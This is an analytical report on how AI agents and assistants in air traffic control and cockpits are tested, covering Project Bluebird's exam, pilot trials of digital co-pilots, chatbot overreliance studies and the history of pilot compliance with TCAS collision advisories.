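An example shows the difference between keeping aircraft apart and ensuring that they stay apart. Suppose aircraft A is flying level at 30,000 feet and aircraft B is at 26,000 feet, waiting to climb to 34,000. In three minutes, they will be less than 5 nautical miles apart. If B climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, it will be safely above A by then, with 2,000 feet between them. A controller who clears B straight to 34,000 feet will probably see no loss of separation. But if B is heavy and climbs at 1,500 feet a minute, it will be only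 500 feet above A.

The college teaches trainees to clear B to 29,000 feet first, then let it climb further once the aircraft have passed each other. B then stays 1,000 feet below A however fast it climbs, even if the radio fails and the controller can't give another instruction. Both methods may produce the same clean record in an exam, but only the college's method is safe if something goes wrong.

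Ninety minutes without a loss of separation is also weak statistical evidence of safety. If losses occur at random at a constant rate, the 95% upper bound on that rate is −ln(0.05)/1.5, or about two an hour. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours without a loss. No instructor could watch that much traffic, but BluebirdDT can simulate a single sector at about 50 times normal speed, so it could run the 3,000 hours in about 60 if the agent could keep up.

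Such a test would be informative only if the simulated aircraft varied as much as real ones. The exam copies the college's simulator, but BluebirdDT can also generate a range of climb rates and speeds based on real flights. If aircraft always climb as expected, a risky instruction can turn out well every time. Expert marking adds most to automatic scoring in these cases, because instructors consider what could have happened as well as what did, and so can still recognise the risk.

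Developers can build some of this judgement into an agent. Mallard, another Bluebird agent, is designed to simulate each plan with different winds, slow pilot responses and 15 minutes without radio contact. It accepts a plan only if the aircraft stay apart in all of these cases. By January 2026, Mallard's developers had tried it on only a few of the exam's exercises. The method also can't protect against a situation nobody thought to simulate.

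### Controllers who understood the agents but didn't trust them

In the transparency study by Procter and colleagues, controllers watched the same two agents at work. Highlighting the relevant aircraft helped them diagnose one of Hawk's faults, but they could not work out why Hawk kept one aircraft on an assigned heading when they thought it could have gone back to its own route. They called this "over controlling". Hawk decides only one instruction at a time, so the display had no longer-term plan to show, and controllers had to infer Hawk's intentions from a list of its earlier instructions.

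The controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling, and trusted them less as a result. Their judgment broadly fits the exam results, in which neither agent had reached a satisfactory standard for safety. Few studies of trust include an independent measure of the system's quality, so this is useful evidence that experienced controllers can recognise a weak agent if they see enough of its work.

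The match is only approximate, however. Procter and colleagues report preliminary findings from controllers' comments, without trust scores or decisions to accept or reject particular instructions. The controller who became increasingly negative about one agent may have been learning where it was weak, which would be better calibration, or may have started to doubt its good instructions too, which could lead to underreliance. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking controllers to accept or reject a mixture of good and bad instructions.

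### How controllers learn to trust colleagues and tools

Controllers already have to decide how much to trust other people and their tools. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed work in two UK operations rooms and interviewed 12 controllers, as well as instructors at a training college. *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) uses this fieldwork to distinguish trust in colleagues, institutions and technology.

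Controllers work regular shifts with the same team, called a watch, and get to know one another's habits. A controller may leave some agreements about handing over aircraft unspoken with a familiar colleague and use shortcuts that save time and fuel, but may be more formal and explicit about their intentions with someone newly qualified. Controllers can work with newcomers because they trust the training and qualification system. This institutional trust is a starting point that experience then adjusts.

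Machine Basic Training could provide a similar starting point for agents. But a newly qualified controller has completed much more than the Basic course, including training and a final check on the sector they control. An agent that passed Machine Basic Training would have completed only the first stage, so controllers would be wrong to treat it as a qualified colleague.

Controllers' trust in tools also varies by situation. One controller told Procter and Rouncefield that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool pointed out were never conflicts, so controllers had to get good at spotting the real ones. Another estimated that a tool was right 90% of the time, but said they were careful in situations where it had caused problems before. Procter and Rouncefield call these differences "trust contours," which resemble what Lee and See call resolution and specificity.

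Knowing which kinds of cases a tool gets wrong is more useful than knowing its average accuracy. Suppose a tool makes 100 predictions and 10 are wrong, all among 20 cases of a kind that controllers recognise. A controller who double-checks those 20 will catch all 10 errors. One who knows only that the tool is 90% reliable, and checks 20 cases at random, will catch two on average.

According to Procter and Rouncefield, controllers learn where to be careful with a tool from experience, colleagues' advice and an understanding of how it works. When in doubt, they compare it with other tools. They are also trained never to make a decision based only on tools.

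The fieldwork is good evidence of how controllers approach the problem, but it didn't measure whether their beliefs about the tools were accurate or whether they always checked when they should have. When asked later, the airline pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning also knew that the warning alone wasn't enough.

Agents may also change faster than controllers can learn about them. Between January and August 2025, Hawk's developers changed how it planned. A controller who had learned to distrust its planning in January would have been too suspicious of it in August. A later update could also introduce a new weakness where controllers had learned to trust it.

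### What the exam leaves out

The exam greatly simplifies communication. Human controllers speak to one pilot at a time on a shared frequency and listen to the pilot repeat each instruction to check that it was heard correctly. The agents send instructions as text, can send several at once and don't have to check the replies. An agent could therefore pass with a plan that needs five instructions in ten seconds, which no controller could deliver by radio.

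Coordination is also easier than in real work. The exam sets the exit conditions in advance, and the agents can't resolve a conflict by negotiating with a neighbouring sector. A satisfactory grade therefore means the aircraft left the sector as agreed, but it is little evidence that the agent could make a sensible agreement. Developers can also turn off the wind if an agent can't cope with it.

Carvell and colleagues plan to work out how the human factors competency should apply to a machine. For trainees, it includes their attitude to training and how they recover from mistakes. An equivalent test for software, which can't lose confidence after an error, could examine whether an agent detects that its plan is failing and alerts a person in time.

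The exam's largest omission is joint work with a controller, since Bluebird's agents control the whole sector while the instructor watches. Yet in an article for *Aerospace America*, Karp and Iannotta report that the project's researchers see decision support as a more realistic use in the medium term. An agent that passes the exam could still be poor at decision support, for example if its recommendations arrived too late for a controller to check, and a weaker agent could be safe to use if its mistakes were easy to spot.

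Procter and Rouncefield describe two ways that controllers and agents might work together. In one, the controller runs the sector and accepts or rejects the agent's recommendations. In the other, the agent runs the sector and the controller intervenes when necessary. Controllers are more likely to lose their skills in the second. UK controllers must control for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified on a sector, and watching an agent for that long may not give them the same practice. Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating controllers between roles and keeping some hands-on work.

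An earlier Bluebird trial came closer to having humans and AI work together. An agent handled recorded traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers handled the layer above. The controllers then commented on the agent's performance. Karp and Iannotta report that the Turing Institute called the results "promising", but give no figures.

### Whether an exam for humans predicts machine failures

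Ninety minutes of traffic is a small sample for judging anyone. It works reasonably well for people because instructors have seen many trainees and know what their mistakes usually mean. A trainee who handles three difficult exercises well is unlikely to fail a much simpler one. This is less certain for software, whose abilities can be uneven in unfamiliar ways. Hawk, for example, could keep aircraft separated throughout a half-hour exam, yet it treated a 12-knot speed difference as a threat.

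A flaw that examiners miss can also affect more sectors in an AI agent than in a human trainee, whose bad habits usually affect only the sectors that person controls. If NATS used the same agent in ten sectors, the flaw would be present in all ten.

The problem is harder for agents that learn by trial and error. Instructors can ask a trainee to explain a decision, and developers can trace Hawk's decisions to its rules, but a neural network's decisions cannot be explained in either way. Assurance Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* imagines that such an agent has passed Machine Basic Training and starts advising a controller on live traffic. It asks whether the exam would need to change for this kind of agent, and what would count as an explanation from one.

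The imagined case also includes a failure that the current exam would probably not reveal. The agent learned from complete, accurate data, but live radar and flight plan data can be late or missing, so its recommendations could become unreliable without any obvious sign to the controller. The agent might treat an aircraft's old position as the current one, whereas a human trainee might notice that the aircraft had stopped moving on the screen and ask what was wrong.

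Developers can test for such failures more thoroughly than any college could test a person. They can run an exercise thousands of times, changing the wind, delaying the radar data or slowing pilots' responses, then ask instructors to mark the runs that look most dangerous. BluebirdDT already generates large numbers of varied scenarios, although Pepper and colleagues say that emergencies such as radio failures and loss of cabin pressure still need to be set up manually. They add that the existing assurance work covers the accuracy of the digital twin, but not the combination of twin and agent.

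The project planned a trial for 2026 in which an agent would receive the same real-time information as controllers at NATS's Swanwick centre. Its instructions would go only to simulated aircraft, and researchers would compare its performance with the controllers'. The trial could reveal problems that do not appear in the fictional Medway sector. But it would not show whether controllers could catch the agent's mistakes, because no controller would have to accept or reject its instructions.

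## Digital co-pilots in simulators and in flight

Developers of cockpit assistants, unlike the Project Bluebird team, usually have pilots work with the system from an early stage, first with a mock-up, then in a simulator and finally in an aircraft. Each step adds conditions the previous one lacked, such as time pressure or real avionics. But the public evidence for several of the most prominent recent trials consists mainly of announcements.

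### A walkthrough with six airline pilots

In a cognitive walkthrough, people go through a task step by step on a design while researchers look for points where a user wouldn't know what to do or would misunderstand the result. The method is cheap because the design doesn't have to fully work yet.

HAIKU, an EU-funded project on teamwork between people and AI in aviation, used this method for an assistant that helps crews change route or destination in bad weather. In *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, Hentati, Letouze and colleagues describe how six airline pilots, with an average of about 9,000 flying hours, worked through a flight from Marseille to Munich and explained their thinking aloud. The pilots used a triangle on the screen to rank three priorities: passenger comfort, airline profit and their own "cognitive comfort". They tried three kinds of assistance:

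- **Decision support** offered three routes, all chosen to serve the pilot's first priority.
- **The cooperative assistant** offered a single route when the threat was minor, and three otherwise.
- **The collaborative assistant** offered two compromises. One spread the sacrifice evenly over the other two priorities, and the other weighed the sacrifice against the gain.

Pilots in the study by Hentati and colleagues tended to find the simplest assistant most useful, mainly because it gave them several options. The researchers had expected the more advanced assistants to improve decisions. The pilots also had trouble understanding "cognitive comfort", which is the kind of problem a walkthrough is good at finding.

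When the cooperative assistant offered one route, pilots decided quickly. Hentati and colleagues suggest that they may have accepted it simply because it was offered, even if it wasn't the best route for them. The Hanover experiment somewhat supports this explanation, but six pilots talking through a mock-up is too little evidence to confirm it.

The walkthrough provides less evidence about trust. Pilots scored an average of 2.75 out of 5 on a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust technology, and using the assistants didn't noticeably change this. The mock-up also showed safety as a fixed grey bar at 100% for every route. That made sense for studying preferences, but it gave pilots no unsafe advice to catch, and no real assistant could guarantee 100% safety.

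### JARVIS: 21 pilots in a simulator

A simulator adds other work. The pilot has an aircraft to fly, so any attention the assistant takes has to come from something else.

JARVIS, another European project, tested an assistant called AIR-DA, which Collins Aerospace and Boeing developed. DLR (2025) ran the study with 21 commercial pilots from 29 September to 30 October 2025. Each pilot flew three situations, once with AIR-DA and once without:

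- During taxi and take-off, it followed the radio exchange with air traffic control and helped the pilot comply with instructions.
- During cruise, it supported situation awareness and decisions.
- Before landing, it helped with preparations for the arrival.

The researchers tracked pilots' eyes, recorded their decisions about the rest of the flight, and measured workload and situation awareness. Afterwards, they asked pilots about their trust in the assistant.

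In November 2025, DLR expected to evaluate the data over the following weeks. The project aimed to provide evidence of improved workflows by mid-2026, according to CORDIS's *Increasing the trustworthiness of AI in aviation*. As of early December 2026, no results from the 21 pilots appear to be public.

Even good results might not show whether pilots would catch AIR-DA's errors, because DLR's description doesn't mention introducing any on purpose. An obvious error to test would be a misheard taxi instruction that sends the aircraft towards the wrong runway.

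### DARWIN: from simulator to light aircraft

DARWIN is a European project to develop digital assistants for flights with fewer pilots. Its leaflet, the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Digital Assistants for Reducing Workload and Increasing collaboratioN*, lists "replacing the second pair of eyes" among the project's aims.

DLR tested one part of the system with 19 commercial pilots in its simulator in June and July 2025. The display showed which tasks were pending and whether the pilot or the software should do them. In one version, pilots had to approve any reassignment of tasks and saw several options for each decision. In the other, the software reassigned tasks by itself and offered a single recommendation. The study could therefore show whether a single recommendation leads pilots to accept it faster and less carefully, as the HAIKU walkthrough suggested.

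Four days after the last test, DLR (2025) announced "initial results" that the display could support work in a cockpit with one pilot. It gave no figures and didn't say which version worked better.

The flights had already taken place in May. In DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* (2025), the partners, who include Honeywell and the aircraft maker Pipistrel, report four flights with four test pilots near Gorizia in Italy. The aircraft was a four-seat Pipistrel Panthera. After some standard flight patterns, the pilots acted out three kinds of emergency:

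- For a drowsy pilot, the system gave several levels of alert and took over some tasks.
- For an incapacitated pilot, it started an emergency automatic landing.
- For a sick passenger, it took on tasks such as suggesting a diversion or contacting air traffic control.

Flying shows that the assistant can work with real avionics, which a simulator can't fully establish. But a pilot who pretends to be drowsy can only test what happens after the system detects the signs. The flight doesn't show whether the system would detect real drowsiness in time, or how often it would raise a false alarm about a pilot who was just looking down at a chart. Only the sick-passenger scenario included a recommendation that pilots might have to accept or reject, since an incapacitated pilot can't do either.

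DLR later made stronger claims, writing on its project page, *DARWIN*, that the flights have "proven the capabilities" of the digital co-pilot and confirm that it can reduce workload and improve situation awareness. DLR gives no measurements to support this and mentions no comparable flights without the assistant, which would be needed to show that workload fell. The project's progress report on CORDIS, which covers the period to the end of 2024, is more cautious and describes some of the project's AI methods as "not yet directly applicable" in a safety-critical cockpit.

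DARWIN was due to end in May 2026. No measured results from the flights, or from a final validation, appear to be public.

### What four test pilots can establish

Test pilots are the right people for a first flight because they are used to unfinished systems, can describe faults precisely, and are well prepared to take over if the software malfunctions. Four flights are enough to find common faults, though rarer ones could easily go unnoticed.

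The flights involved too few pilots to show how ordinary crews would use the assistant, and adding more test pilots wouldn't solve the problem. Test pilots know that an emergency is coming and expect experimental software to fail, so they are probably more likely than airline pilots to question bad advice. An airline pilot might receive the same advice at the end of a night flight, after the assistant had been right for months.

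The difference could also make the assistant look less useful than it is. A highly skilled pilot who is ready for an emergency may need little help, while a less experienced one might benefit a great deal.

DARWIN's developers see light aircraft as a step towards airliners. That is reasonable for developing the technology, but a four-seat aircraft that one person normally flies is a poor test of what happens when an airliner's crew is cut from two pilots to one.

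### An AI search tool in a Learjet

The US Air Force and Stanford University tested a narrower assistant that runs on an iPad and searches checklists and manuals when something goes wrong. According to Stanford Report's *Stanford researchers, Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (2026), the researchers used a full-motion simulator for failures too dangerous to attempt in the air. Then 24 pilots from the Air Force's Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, once with the assistant and once without.

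The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier tool from the same laboratory, used the same method. It split aircraft manuals into short, overlapping passages and converted each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning. When a pilot asked a question or a warning came on, the software found the ten passages closest in meaning and gave them to the language model, together with live flight data and the weather at nearby airports.

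Three professional pilots tried LeRAAT in a simulator, where they faced a suspected fuel leak and then a hydraulic failure shortly before landing. They liked that it could compare airports. Those who followed its advice resolved the problems faster, but with only three pilots, the difference could easily be chance. The pilots also wanted the tool to include more information from official notices to pilots, which announce things like runway closures.

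Schlichting and colleagues give no error rate for LeRAAT. Stanford's researchers say they worked extensively to reduce made-up answers in the newer assistant, but by January 2026 Stanford and the Air Force had not published an error rate for it and were still analysing the Learjet flights.

There is also no published account of how pilots checked the assistant's answers. A member of the test team said the flights helped show what information pilots trusted and what follow-up questions they asked. Pilots could check an answer independently by opening the manual at the relevant page, but not by asking the assistant a follow-up question, because its second answer may rest on the same misunderstanding as the first.

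| Trial | Pilots | What the developers have said | Measured results from pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAIKU walkthrough | 6 | All three assistants would be useful | Ratings and observations |
| JARVIS simulator | 21 | Data under evaluation | None found |
| DARWIN simulator | 19 | The display can support single-pilot work | None found |
| DARWIN flights | 4 | Capabilities "proven", workload reduced | None found |
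| Air Force and Stanford Learjet | 24 | Data under analysis | None found |

### When having the manual was not enough

*A Pilot Study*, by Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, does report what happened when a language model gave pilots wrong advice in a simulator. The researchers recruited 23 pilots, mostly private pilots, for simulated flights from Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado. Some used a chatbot based on the language model Claude 3 Opus that could retrieve information from the aircraft's manuals. The others used LISA, a tool the researchers built from accident reports to give short, unprompted warnings.

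In the first scenario, the engine produced too little power for a safe climb, and the pilot needed to notice this and abandon the take-off. None of the 11 pilots with the chatbot did so, compared with 80% of those with LISA. In the second scenario, the engine worked but the hot, thin air made it hard to climb. Only 4 of the 11 pilots with the chatbot got safely above the mountains, while everyone with LISA did.

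Nine of the 11 pilots had stopped using the chatbot by then. The other two received wrong advice about the flaps, the panels on the wing that add lift and drag. The aircraft's handbook called for raised flaps in those conditions. Although the right manual was available, the chatbot gave advice that suits most training aircraft, and both pilots crashed.

This is a clear example of overreliance, but it doesn't show that the chatbot made crashes more common. The study had no group without an assistant, and five of the nine pilots who ignored the chatbot also crashed. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that most of the pilots already had the same mistaken idea about flaps. The chatbot did harm by confirming that idea when a pilot sensibly asked about it.

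The design of the comparison also favours LISA. Its developers chose scenarios that resembled past accidents, which LISA was designed to recognise, and it could warn pilots who hadn't thought to ask a question. They report no test in which LISA gave a false warning, so it is unclear whether pilots would also follow it when it was wrong.

Claude 3 Opus is an old model, but newer ones can make the same kind of mistake. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 73 emergency tasks in simulated cockpits of two light aircraft. The models had to operate switches and read instruments without access to the handbook. A run counted as a success only if the model achieved every goal and broke no safety rule.

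The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6% of runs. Most failed runs achieved the essential outcome, such as restarting the engine, but left other required steps undone. Several models gave reasons for their mistakes that sounded right in general but conflicted with the handbook for that aircraft, as the flap advice had.

GPT-5.6-sol's average success rate combines tasks it completed reliably with tasks it often failed. It attempted each task three times and succeeded every time on 39 of the 73 tasks (53.4%), which account for 117 of its 159 successful runs. On the other 34 tasks, it succeeded in only 42 of 102 runs (41%). To calibrate their trust and know when to check the model closely, pilots would need to know which tasks were in which group.

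Yuan and colleagues tested models without pilots, so their results don't show how often a crew would catch the errors. Access to the handbook would probably help the models, and newer models may do better. But reports on the cockpit trials need to include this kind of error rate alongside pilots' ratings.

### Politeness and novelty

Pilots' ratings of an assistant can be misleading when its developers are in the room. In the Telluride experiment, pilots rated their assistant's helpfulness on a five-point scale. In later interviews, those who had given the chatbot a 3 or 4 said they had barely used it or had not wanted to offend the researchers.

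This happened even though, as a precaution, the researchers told pilots that they were comparing two systems and revealed which one each pilot had used only after the rating. Pilots probably feel more pressure to be kind when there is one new system and everyone knows who made it. In DARWIN, DLR both designed the task display and ran the study of it. The results may still be right, but this is a reason to give more weight to eye tracking and pilots' decisions than to their compliments. An outside organisation could also collect the ratings.

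Novelty can raise or lower ratings. Pilots may enjoy an assistant for an afternoon but find its messages tiresome after a month. They may also rate it poorly because they haven't learned to use it, as may have happened with HAIKU's "cognitive comfort" setting.

Tests of a new system are likely to underestimate overreliance, because pilots tend to watch an unfamiliar system closely and may check it less once it has become routine. Developers could test this by bringing the same pilots back after several weeks of use and only then introducing an error.

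### Whether an assistant can replace a pilot

JARVIS and DARWIN are both meant to help airlines fly with fewer pilots. The nearer-term proposal is extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot flies during cruise while the other rests. Single-pilot operations would leave one pilot in charge for the whole flight.

Manufacturers begin their case with the record of automation, and EASA accepts in its description of the industry's plans that past technology has made aircraft systems more resilient and supported pilots better. Cruise is usually the quietest part of a flight, and the resting pilot would still be on board. An assistant could monitor the aircraft without getting tired and detect if the pilot at the controls fell asleep or became ill. If the other pilot came back better rested, the landing might be safer.

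Supporters can also point out that human crews make mistakes. Matthew George, chief executive of Merlin, which develops automated flying systems, said in a CNN story carried by KRDO that human error still causes 80% of aviation accidents. Two pilots looking at the same wrong recommendation don't always correct each other. An assistant should therefore only have to perform as well as real crews do.

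The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, however, because accident statistics leave out the errors that a second pilot caught. Suppose a pilot makes a potentially fatal mistake on one flight in 1,000, and a colleague catches 99% of these mistakes. There will be one accident in 100,000 flights, caused entirely by human error. If software that catches 98% replaces the colleague, the accident rate doubles.

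Pilots' unions argue that this second person is irreplaceable. On 6 December 2026, the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined a campaign led by IFALPA and the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) to keep at least two pilots in every passenger cockpit. In ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, argues that two pilots check each other's work, share the load in an emergency, and can take over if one is incapacitated. The unions want AI to support a crew of two rather than replace one of the pilots.

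Their argument is especially strong when the assistant gives advice. With two pilots, one can question a recommendation that the other is about to accept. If the assistant replaces one of them and also makes the recommendation, only one person is left to notice its mistakes. That person would also have to recognise when to wake the other pilot. An airliner would travel about 70 kilometres if the resting pilot needed five minutes to return and understand the problem.

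Airlines could save money and pilots could lose jobs, so both sides have interests beyond safety, which makes EASA's research important. The Dutch and German aerospace centres carried it out. The German centre, DLR, is also a partner in JARVIS and DARWIN, so the conclusions can't easily be dismissed as the work of the technology's opponents. The research included experiments in an Airbus A350 simulator in September 2024. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) examined workload, situation awareness and decisions on normal flights and after failures.

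EASA concluded that it "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" that flying with one pilot during cruise is as safe as today's two-pilot operations. This applies to current cockpit designs and "within the limits of the research". EASA will need more research and new technology before it can recommend single-pilot cruise, according to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). EASA had already moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025).

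EASA did not find that a future cockpit with a good assistant would be unsafe, so manufacturers can reasonably keep developing such a cockpit. But the burden of proof is on those who want to remove a pilot, and the trials so far do little to meet it. JARVIS and DARWIN compared pilots with and without an assistant, and HAIKU asked pilots how useful its assistants would be compared with flying alone. These comparisons don't show that an assistant can replace a second pilot, since it could easily be better than no help and still be worse than a colleague.

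Accident rates can't settle the question before approval either. Schlichting and colleagues cite a rate of one accident per 1.6 million flights. Showing with 95% confidence that a new operation was at least as safe would take about 4.8 million flights without an accident. The evidence will have to come largely from simulators, where researchers could give the same failures to ordinary two-pilot crews and to single pilots with an assistant, and make the assistant wrong in some of them.

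## Collision avoidance advice: what pilots did once a system was in service

Airliners have carried the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) for decades. It warns pilots when another aircraft comes too close, then instructs them to climb, descend or level off. Engineers wrote its rules by hand, so it isn't AI in the modern sense. But its long record makes it possible to compare what designers expected pilots to do with the advice with what pilots did, which can't yet be done for newer systems.

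### How TCAS issues an instruction

TCAS tracks nearby aircraft from their transponder replies and estimates the time until it would meet each one by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed. Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each close at 16 nautical miles a minute, so at 8 miles apart they have 30 seconds. The crew first hear "traffic, traffic", which alerts them to look for the other aircraft. If the danger persists, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

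The rules require crews to comply without working out the reason, partly because they have so little time. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) gives the standard assumption that a pilot starts to respond within 5 seconds. A level aircraft then needs about 3 more seconds to reach the required 1,500 feet a minute. That is 25 feet a second, so another 5 seconds of thought would reduce separation by 125 feet.

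The other reason is coordination. A crew can't hear what the other aircraft's system has advised, so a pilot who departs from their own system's advice, however sensibly, may choose the same manoeuvre as the other crew.

Pilots also have few chances to learn from experience when to trust the advice. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) cites estimates of one resolution advisory per 5,500 to 6,500 flight hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive one about every eight or nine years.

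### Two crews and one controller over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two were both flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on crossing paths. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigator, reconstructs the last minute:

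| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller begins an instruction to descend quickly | |
| 36 | Pilots begin to descend; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend"; pilots comply about 2 seconds later |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew report their TCAS descent to the controller |
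| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people.

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The instructor, who was in command, replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot flying briefly pulled back on the controls, then pushed forward again after the controller repeated the instruction to descend. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was on their left.

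The Tupolev crew relied too little on TCAS and too much on the controller. Their choice is understandable because the controller had spoken first, sounded urgent and mentioned the other traffic, and pilots normally obey controllers. All three pilots in the cockpit had received TCAS training, but BFU found that the international and national rules and the manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

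The controller was working alone because his employer had for years tolerated one controller resting during quiet nights. He noticed the conflict too late, and the Boeing's crew did not report their descent until 13 seconds before the collision.

The danger of controllers' instructions conflicting with TCAS was known before the Überlingen collision. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) reports that two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people missed each other by about 35 feet in January 2001, after a controller's instruction conflicted with TCAS. EUROCONTROL was also preparing a bulletin on the subject when the Überlingen collision happened. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (Law, 2002) describes five events in which a poor response to TCAS reduced safety. In the first, a controller gave an instruction in the opposite direction to the TCAS advice.

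### A rule to comply, and software that expects disobedience

BFU concluded that the design of TCAS requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory, even if that means departing from a controller's instructions, the news outlet FlightGlobal reported. The rules now clearly require this too. *ACAS II Bulletin* (2016) states that crews must follow a resolution advisory promptly, and that nothing else on the traffic display entitles them to leave their clearance. The exception, according to the pilots' information service OPSGROUP, is when complying would put the aircraft in greater danger, for example by flying it into terrain or causing a stall. Crews must also tell the controller at once if an advisory takes them away from their clearance, according to guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association.

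Engineers also changed the software to allow for a crew not following its advice. At Überlingen, both aircraft were descending, yet neither system reversed its advice. According to EUROCONTROL, the version then in use would not reverse an instruction if the two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude. The next version, 7.1, detects when one aircraft isn't complying and reverses the instruction to the other. It does this only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least 4 remain before the closest approach, so that pilots have time to respond.

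### How often pilots complied

Michalski and Drozdowski measured compliance from 12 months of radar recordings over the busiest part of Europe. They found 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds, and judged the responses by two methods. In the first, they checked whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed after 8 seconds. In the second, they allowed for the pilot's reaction time and for how quickly an aircraft can change its vertical speed.

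| Response after 8 seconds | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak, or none | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 4% |

The international associations of pilots and controllers publicised the first set of figures. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!* says that 34% of aircraft manoeuvred in the opposite direction to the TCAS instruction, which is almost certainly a large overestimate. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet a minute when TCAS instructs it to level off. A pilot who reacts after 5 seconds and then slows the climb at the standard rate will still be climbing at about 550 feet a minute 8 seconds after the instruction. The first method could count that correct response as opposite. Michalski and Drozdowski acknowledge that the method may have overcounted such cases, and about nine in ten of the "opposite" responses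 were to instructions to level off.

By either method, only between a fifth and a third of pilots fully complied with climb and descend instructions, which is worrying. Pilots in level flight complied least. By the second method, 2 of the 38 who received such an instruction followed it fully, and 24 showed no response. The sample is small and the radar data updated only every 4 seconds, but a timing error of a few seconds is unlikely to explain so large a shortfall.

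Weak responses to the advisories seem to leave a smaller vertical gap. In the close encounters with a descend instruction, the aircraft passed an average of 407 feet apart vertically when the crew complied (4 cases), 295 feet when they responded too weakly (12 cases) and 60 feet when they did the opposite (2 cases). SKYbrary's *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* (2025) still lists failure to follow these advisories among Europe's top five operational hazards.

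### Why pilots departed from the advice

From a survey of 3,800 pilots, EUROCONTROL estimated that crews did not properly follow about 11% of advisories. This may differ from the radar figures partly because some pilots did not realise they had failed to comply. By the second radar method, about 10% of responses were absent or opposite, which a pilot would probably remember. A further 31% were in the right direction but too weak, and many of those pilots may have thought they had complied.

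In the survey, 131 pilots gave a reason for not following an advisory:

- 59 had seen the other aircraft and decided to avoid it by eye.
- 20 said the advisory ended before they could respond.
- 14 were too close to the ground.
- 6 did not trust TCAS.
- 5 had contradictory instructions from a controller.

The other 27 gave various reasons, such as parallel approaches. EUROCONTROL considers that about 38% of the departures from the advice may have been legitimate. This estimate is generous because it includes the six pilots who did not trust the system.

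Distrust therefore explains little of the non-compliance. A questionnaire before deployment could have shown high trust in TCAS without showing that pilots would prefer their own eyes to its advice. Reliance on sight can't explain all the non-compliance either. Michalski and Drozdowski point out that compliance was also poor at high altitude, where pilots are less likely to see the other aircraft in time.

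One of EUROCONTROL's cases shows why looking out of the window is a poor substitute for following the system's advice. A business jet on approach received a "climb" instruction because of a light Cessna ahead. The crew could see the Cessna and kept descending, without realising that it was descending too. They passed it at the same altitude, about 370 metres away. Had they climbed, the vertical gap would have been more than 250 feet. According to a later FlightGlobal report, IFALPA also says that the aircraft a pilot can see may not be the one on the display.

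Pilots may also learn from experience that the advice is often unnecessary. About two-thirds of the advisories in the radar study were instructions to level off, typically issued when an aircraft was climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude and another aircraft was at the next level. Most such aircraft would have levelled off anyway. Olszta and Olson, of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, studied 36,689 advisories in the US because aviation organisations wanted fewer alerts that crews perceived as unnecessary. Parasuraman and Riley described the same false-alarm problem, but here the rules forbid pilots to act on their doubts.

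### What a simulator can predict

In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) tested airline pilots in a simulator with busy traffic arriving at Dallas/Fort Worth. On average, pilots complied for 96.6% of the time an advisory lasted, but they complied fully in only 68% of runs, so reporting the average alone would understate how often pilots departed from an advisory.

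The 68% is not directly comparable with the radar figures, and the experiment took place long after TCAS entered service. Pritchett and Fleming also urged pilots to use their best judgment, which may have encouraged them to depart from the advisories. Still, full compliance was far from universal in the simulator, so human-in-the-loop tests can expose this kind of problem before deployment. The standard assumption of a prompt, full response matched what pilots did in service much less closely than the simulator results did.

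Tests may also overstate how well pilots respond to advisories if the pilots know one is coming. In EUROCONTROL's survey, 58% of pilots who reported not following an advisory said their simulator training warned them in advance that one would occur, compared with 46% of pilots who had followed theirs. Other differences between the groups could explain this, but it is easy to run an exercise without the warning.

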